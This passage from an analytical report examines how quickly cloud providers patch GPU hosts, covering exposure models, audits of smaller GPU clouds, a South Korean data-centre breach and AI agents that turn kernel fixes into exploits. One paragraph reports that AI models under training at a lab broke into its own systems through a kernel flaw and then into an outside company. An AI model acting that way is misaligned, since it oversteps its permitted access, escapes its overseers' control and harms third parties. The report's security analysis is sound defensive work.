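| Installs a live patch everywhere within a day | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| Starts restarting hosts at once | 6 days | 11 days |
| Waits for each host's next stop, on a 14-day cycle | 8 days | 15 days |
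| Waits for a 54-day training run to end, then restarts hosts | 33 days | 65 days |
| Waits 35 days, then restarts hosts | 41 days | 46 days |
| Waits for each host's next stop, on a 90-day cycle | 46 days | 91 days |

In the third, fourth and last rows, the flaw is equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle or training run, so the average wait is half the length of that cycle or run.

Attackers may learn of a flaw before the provider starts work on it. An attacker who understood the Januscape fix on the day Linux developers merged it had 18 days before OVHcloud received the alert. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixes often take dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to get from the main version of Linux into the versions people run. This delay affects ordinary hosts as much as GPU hosts.

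### Batching and customer deferral

Providers batch routine fixes, as Google does on its 90-day schedule and Meta does with its maintenance trains. But ordinary hosts also wait for routine fixes, up to 90 days for firmware under Meta's fleet-wide targets.

A regular maintenance cycle can help security because the provider doesn't have to negotiate each stop. Google's two-week schedule for most of its smaller GPU machines gives it frequent chances to restart the hosts. A provider that stopped GPU machines only when customers agreed could leave some hosts unpatched for much longer.

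The main danger of batching fixes is that a provider may treat a serious one as routine. For more than two weeks, the Januscape fix was one of many changes to Linux, with no public sign that it was an emergency. A provider that rushes only well-known fixes would have left it for the next planned stop.

When customers can defer maintenance, the mean exposure depends on how many of them use the time they are allowed. In the example with a 35-day limit, if the customers on 10% of hosts wait the full period and the others don't wait at all, the mean exposure is 9.5 days. If the customers on half the hosts wait, it is 23.5 days. No provider seems to publish the share of hosts whose customers wait. Customers can't defer maintenance on Google's large GPU machines, or in most emergencies elsewhere.

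Some fixes require action from the customer as well as the provider. In November 2026, Google warned of three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors that could let one program infer another's data. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), Google had already blocked attacks between VMs and between a VM and its host. To protect programs inside a VM from each other, customers still had to patch the guest and then stop and start the VM, since an ordinary reboot was not enough.

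The affected machines include Google's G4 GPU series. If a developer lets a job run for another month before stopping it, this protection stays off for that month. The risk is probably low if every program in the guest belongs to the same training job, and higher if the guest runs code from outsiders.

### Waiting for jobs, spare GPUs and failed restarts

Lao and colleagues disagree that operators wait for training runs to end. They write that security upgrades and other maintenance "cannot be deferred" because these runs last for weeks or months, and that this work often requires rebooting servers or switches. They add that new training hardware needs unusually frequent maintenance, including urgent security patches.

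The researchers built a system for handling interruptions, so they have some reason to stress how common interruptions are. They also don't report how quickly anyone installs patches. But the operator of a training job that already stops several times a day, as Meta's Llama 3 run did, gains little by avoiding one more restart.

Oracle's rule for firmware upgrades on linked GPU hosts is an exception. It is the clearest published case of a fix that may have to wait for a job to finish, although the rule doesn't show how long customers usually take.

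Large operators often have spare hosts. Lao and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000, and that Google keeps standby groups of TPUs partly for rolling maintenance. Smaller providers may not have spare hosts, but they can still act quickly if they are willing to interrupt all their customers, as Nebius did for its GPU firmware upgrade in December 2025.

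The fear that hosts won't come back after a restart has some basis, as OVHcloud's failed restarts showed. Lao and colleagues also cite research that found GPU servers fail orders of magnitude more often than ordinary cloud servers. That research covers failures in general, not failures after a restart, but it suggests that an operator of a large GPU cluster should expect to lose some hosts. There is no public evidence that this fear has delayed a particular security patch.

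None of these reasons for delay apply if the provider can install the fix without a restart. Google did this for both Januscape and Zapscape, so it didn't need to delay the fixes to avoid stopping training jobs.

### Patch times at the largest providers

No large cloud provider seems to publish separate patch times for GPU hosts and ordinary hosts. Google Cloud's bulletins give no completion date for its Januscape live patches, but they show that it had finished patching against Zapscape, including on any affected GPU hosts, within 17 days of the fix being merged into Linux.

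Google also seems able to fix lower layers quickly. On August 11, Google Cloud disclosed flaws in the firmware behind Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential VMs, and said it had already upgraded its servers. AMD's new microcode for the Turin flaws became public on September 23, about seven weeks before Google's announcement. Google may have used the G4 machines' regular maintenance stops to install it.

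These examples probably make Google look faster than it typically is, because a company can often wait until it has finished patching to announce a flaw. They also depend on chipmakers telling some customers about flaws before publication, which lets those customers prepare or even install the fix before most attackers learn of the flaw. A small GPU cloud without this early access can't start until the flaw is public.

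There is no good evidence that Google applies urgent fixes later on its GPU hosts than on its other hosts. A delay is more likely for routine fixes that need a restart on its large GPU machines, because Google can empty an ordinary host at any time but typically waits up to 90 days for a large GPU machine. Without patch dates for both kinds of host, nobody outside Google can measure the difference.

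### What SemiAnalysis found on smaller GPU clouds

The evidence about smaller providers is more direct. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe the results in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, where "neoclouds" are cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. For many of the checks, the team compared a cluster's software with the oldest versions that contain all the published security fixes.

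On the worst cluster, which several customers shared, all the software was more than two years out of date. The provider had also made several configuration mistakes. The team found three possible ways for one customer to run code in another customer's systems, and demonstrated one of them in an afternoon, using two accounts of its own.

At several providers, the team could still use a 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's container software to break out of a container and take control of the VM around it. The team did not try to break out of the VM. The VM gave these customers a second layer of protection, which clouds that separate customers only by containers lack.

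Some well-known providers also had outdated software. Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum, although Azure passed four other version checks, which covered NVIDIA's CUDA software, two container programs and network card firmware. A lower-rated provider, which the team doesn't name, failed all four. Only a handful of providers tracked security bulletins automatically. The others largely relied on a fixed patching cycle of a month or longer.

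These tests show that outdated software is common on GPU clouds, but they don't show that disruptive stops are the cause. Container software and cluster management tools run above the hypervisor, so updating them doesn't normally require a host restart. Replacing the GPU driver would interrupt a job, but live migration wouldn't help because the driver usually runs inside the guest and would move with it. Of the items on this list, only a network card firmware update would usually disrupt the host's hardware.

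Providers' responses to the team's reports also suggest other causes. The provider with the two-year-old software needed several reminders over a few months, then fixed most of the problems by upgrading one program. Another provider, which had exposed information about customers including a national intelligence agency, fixed this within a week. Poor monitoring and slow management seem to explain the difference better than the price of idle GPUs.

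The team's audit tool checks only what a customer can see, so it can't show whether the host kernel or hypervisor is up to date. Those are the updates that live migration would help most with. The team interviewed providers and customers but doesn't report when each provider patched its hosts. It also didn't test ordinary clouds, so its results can't show that GPU clouds are worse.

A better test would compare GPU hosts with ordinary hosts at the same provider. For each important fix, the provider would publish how long the fix took to reach half the hosts of each type, and how long to reach all of them. Providers almost certainly have this data already.

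### What a late patch exposes when one customer has the whole host

On a shared host, the most obvious attacker is another customer. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, usually avoid this risk. Nanos and colleagues report that these labs rent bare metal clusters and generally give the provider only read access to their systems. An attacker would most want to steal a lab's model weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone with a complete copy can run the model without paying to train it.

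Renting whole hosts rules out some attacks and leaves others:

| Attack | Guest on a shared host | Guest that fills a host | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the host attacks the hypervisor | Possible | No other customer on the host | No other customer on the host |
| An intruder in the customer's own system attacks the layer below | Could reach the host and its other guests | Could reach the host and perhaps the provider's network | Could reach the firmware |
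| An intruder uses the provider's management network | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| An earlier customer has altered the firmware | Unlikely, unless a guest controlled the device | Depends on which devices guests control | Possible if the provider doesn't restrict access |

An intruder might get into a lab's guest VM with a stolen password or through a malicious software package. That may be enough to read any weights stored there. But a large model's weights may be split across many hosts, and taking over one host could give the intruder a route to the others. If the provider limits outgoing traffic from the host, an intruder who controls the host could also remove that limit and copy the weights out faster. Security software inside the guest might not detect any of this.

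The intruder could even be one of the lab's own AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was training and testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nanos and colleagues describe how the models first gained more control over OpenAI's own systems, partly through a recent Linux kernel flaw that was already public. So a lab can benefit from patching its hosts promptly even if it trusts everyone with access to them.

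The networks that providers use to manage their servers are another weak point. SemiAnalysis found that some providers had left the network for their servers' management controllers open to customers. On one cluster, a single provider key gave full control of every host. On another, the provider had left a default network setting active, and the team could list 532 machine names and other connections on the InfiniBand network, including some belonging to other customers.

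Patching the host kernel would not fix these mistakes. Old firmware in a management controller could make them worse, but the provider can usually update and restart that controller without stopping the host. The need to keep a training job running is therefore a poor excuse for leaving the firmware unpatched.

Altered firmware may stay on a server after the provider erases its disks. NVIDIA's BlueField network cards each contain a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. Providers often use these cards to keep customers' networks apart. But a bare-metal customer has full control of the server, and according to Nanos and colleagues, anyone with that control can also reach the card's computer in its default mode and install new software on it.

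If a customer alters a card in this way, reinstalling the server's operating system does not remove the change, so the next customer inherits it. SemiAnalysis had checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one host where a customer could reach the card. It recommends blocking this access and reinstalling the card's software whenever a server changes hands.

A good time to patch a host is between customers, when there is no job to interrupt. But a lab may rent the same hosts for years, so later firmware fixes have to wait for maintenance stops. On bare metal, a hypervisor flaw like Januscape matters only if the customer runs its own VMs. A late hypervisor patch may therefore pose little risk to a frontier lab, and a late firmware update considerably more.

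### The NHN Cloud breach

On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, a South Korean cloud company, disclosed an attack on the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 200 institutions and companies use the centre. The first known intrusion attempt came on November 29.

NHN Cloud says the attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. It later found malicious code on some of its hypervisors, along with records of some customers' VMs on those hypervisors communicating with outside servers. It blocked the addresses involved, isolated the affected systems, replaced credentials and installed patches. It also suspended an operations management tool where it had found signs of the compromise.

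KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) lists what was still unknown on December 7. NHN Cloud had not identified the flaw or the driver version, explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, or said how many customers the attack affected. Nobody had confirmed a leak of personal data, but Faisal reports that NHN Cloud said the attack had exposed the content of services on some customers' servers.

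The Polish technology site Spider's Web blamed the breach on a failure to update drivers in its headline, *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026). The public facts don't support this. For the headline to be right, NVIDIA would have to have released a fix before the attack, and NHN Cloud would have to have left it uninstalled. Even then, the company might have delayed for reasons unrelated to the cost of stopping GPUs. NHN Cloud says it has since installed patches, but hasn't said which ones or when they became available.

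The breach shows that an attacker can get into an AI data centre through GPU software and that malicious code can end up on the hypervisors that run customers' VMs. It would be relevant to maintenance delays if the investigation found that a fix had been delayed until a convenient time to stop the hosts.

### How much AI shortens the time to an attack

A fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Pu and colleagues gave an AI agent the fixes for 100 Linux kernel flaws that security researchers had previously exploited. The agent triggered 56 of the flaws in the unpatched kernel. Each success took about 12 minutes on average and cost $2.49.

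Triggering a flaw usually just crashes the system, and an attacker must do more to take control. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both steps, using programs without their source code. The best agent triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and produced a working attack in 20. On a sample of 20 tasks, access to the patched program raised the number of working attacks from two to five. This matters for GPU hosts because vendors often release firmware only in compiled form, which used to make it harder for attackers to learn from a fix.

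Neither team tested attacks from a guest on its host, which may be harder. But both used models that AI companies have since improved on, so their success rates may be lower than current models would achieve.

Real attacks have also sped up. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports figures from Rapid7, a security company, for the time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. In 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 (2026) also counted 146 new high-severity flaws that attackers had exploited, up from 71 the year before. The company sells protection against such attacks, and the timing depends partly on how quickly officials update the list.

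*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an even shorter time. Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, estimates that attackers first used flaws a mean of seven days *before* a patch came out. No patching schedule could have prevented those first attacks, though quick patching would have limited later ones. Mandiant does not consider AI the direct cause of the breaches it saw in 2025, and blames most of them on ordinary human and system failures.

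The number of known flaws has changed less than many people expected. Nanos and colleagues found no significant change in the number of published flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver and CUDA, or in PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. The number of Linux kernel flaws was on course for a record in August 2026 but had been near its long-term median in June.

They did find increases among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, and in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole. They suggest the second increase may have more to do with how quickly that software is changing and how many people now use it. Because they ran many comparisons, some of the significant results could be due to chance.

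These counts weaken the argument that AI has already produced a flood of new flaws that GPU providers have to patch. They are still consistent with the evidence that attacks are getting faster, since attackers could exploit the same number of flaws in less time.

The next table applies the exposure model to faster attacks. It gives the average time a host remains unpatched after attackers have a working method, assuming the same illustrative day of preparation and ten-day rollout. The first two rows use Rapid7's medians as rough stand-ins for when attacks begin.

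| When attackers have a working method | No deferral | 35-day deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Day 8.5 | 0.3 days | 32.5 days |
| Day 5 | 1.8 days | 36 days |
| Day 1 | 5 days | 40 days |

When the attack arrives on day 5 instead of day 8.5, a provider that patches promptly is exposed for nearly six times as long. A provider that defers patching by 35 days is exposed for only 11% longer, because its exposure was already long. Faster attacks remove much of the safety that prompt patching provided and make live patching more valuable.

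AI can also help defenders. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's abilities in this field, reports that agents can now find flaws, write patches and check them without human help. This could help providers prepare fixes faster. In the example, though, cutting preparation from a day to an hour would reduce mean exposure only from 6 days to about 5, or from 41 to about 40 with the deferral. AI might help GPU providers more by writing live patches for fixes that currently need a restart.
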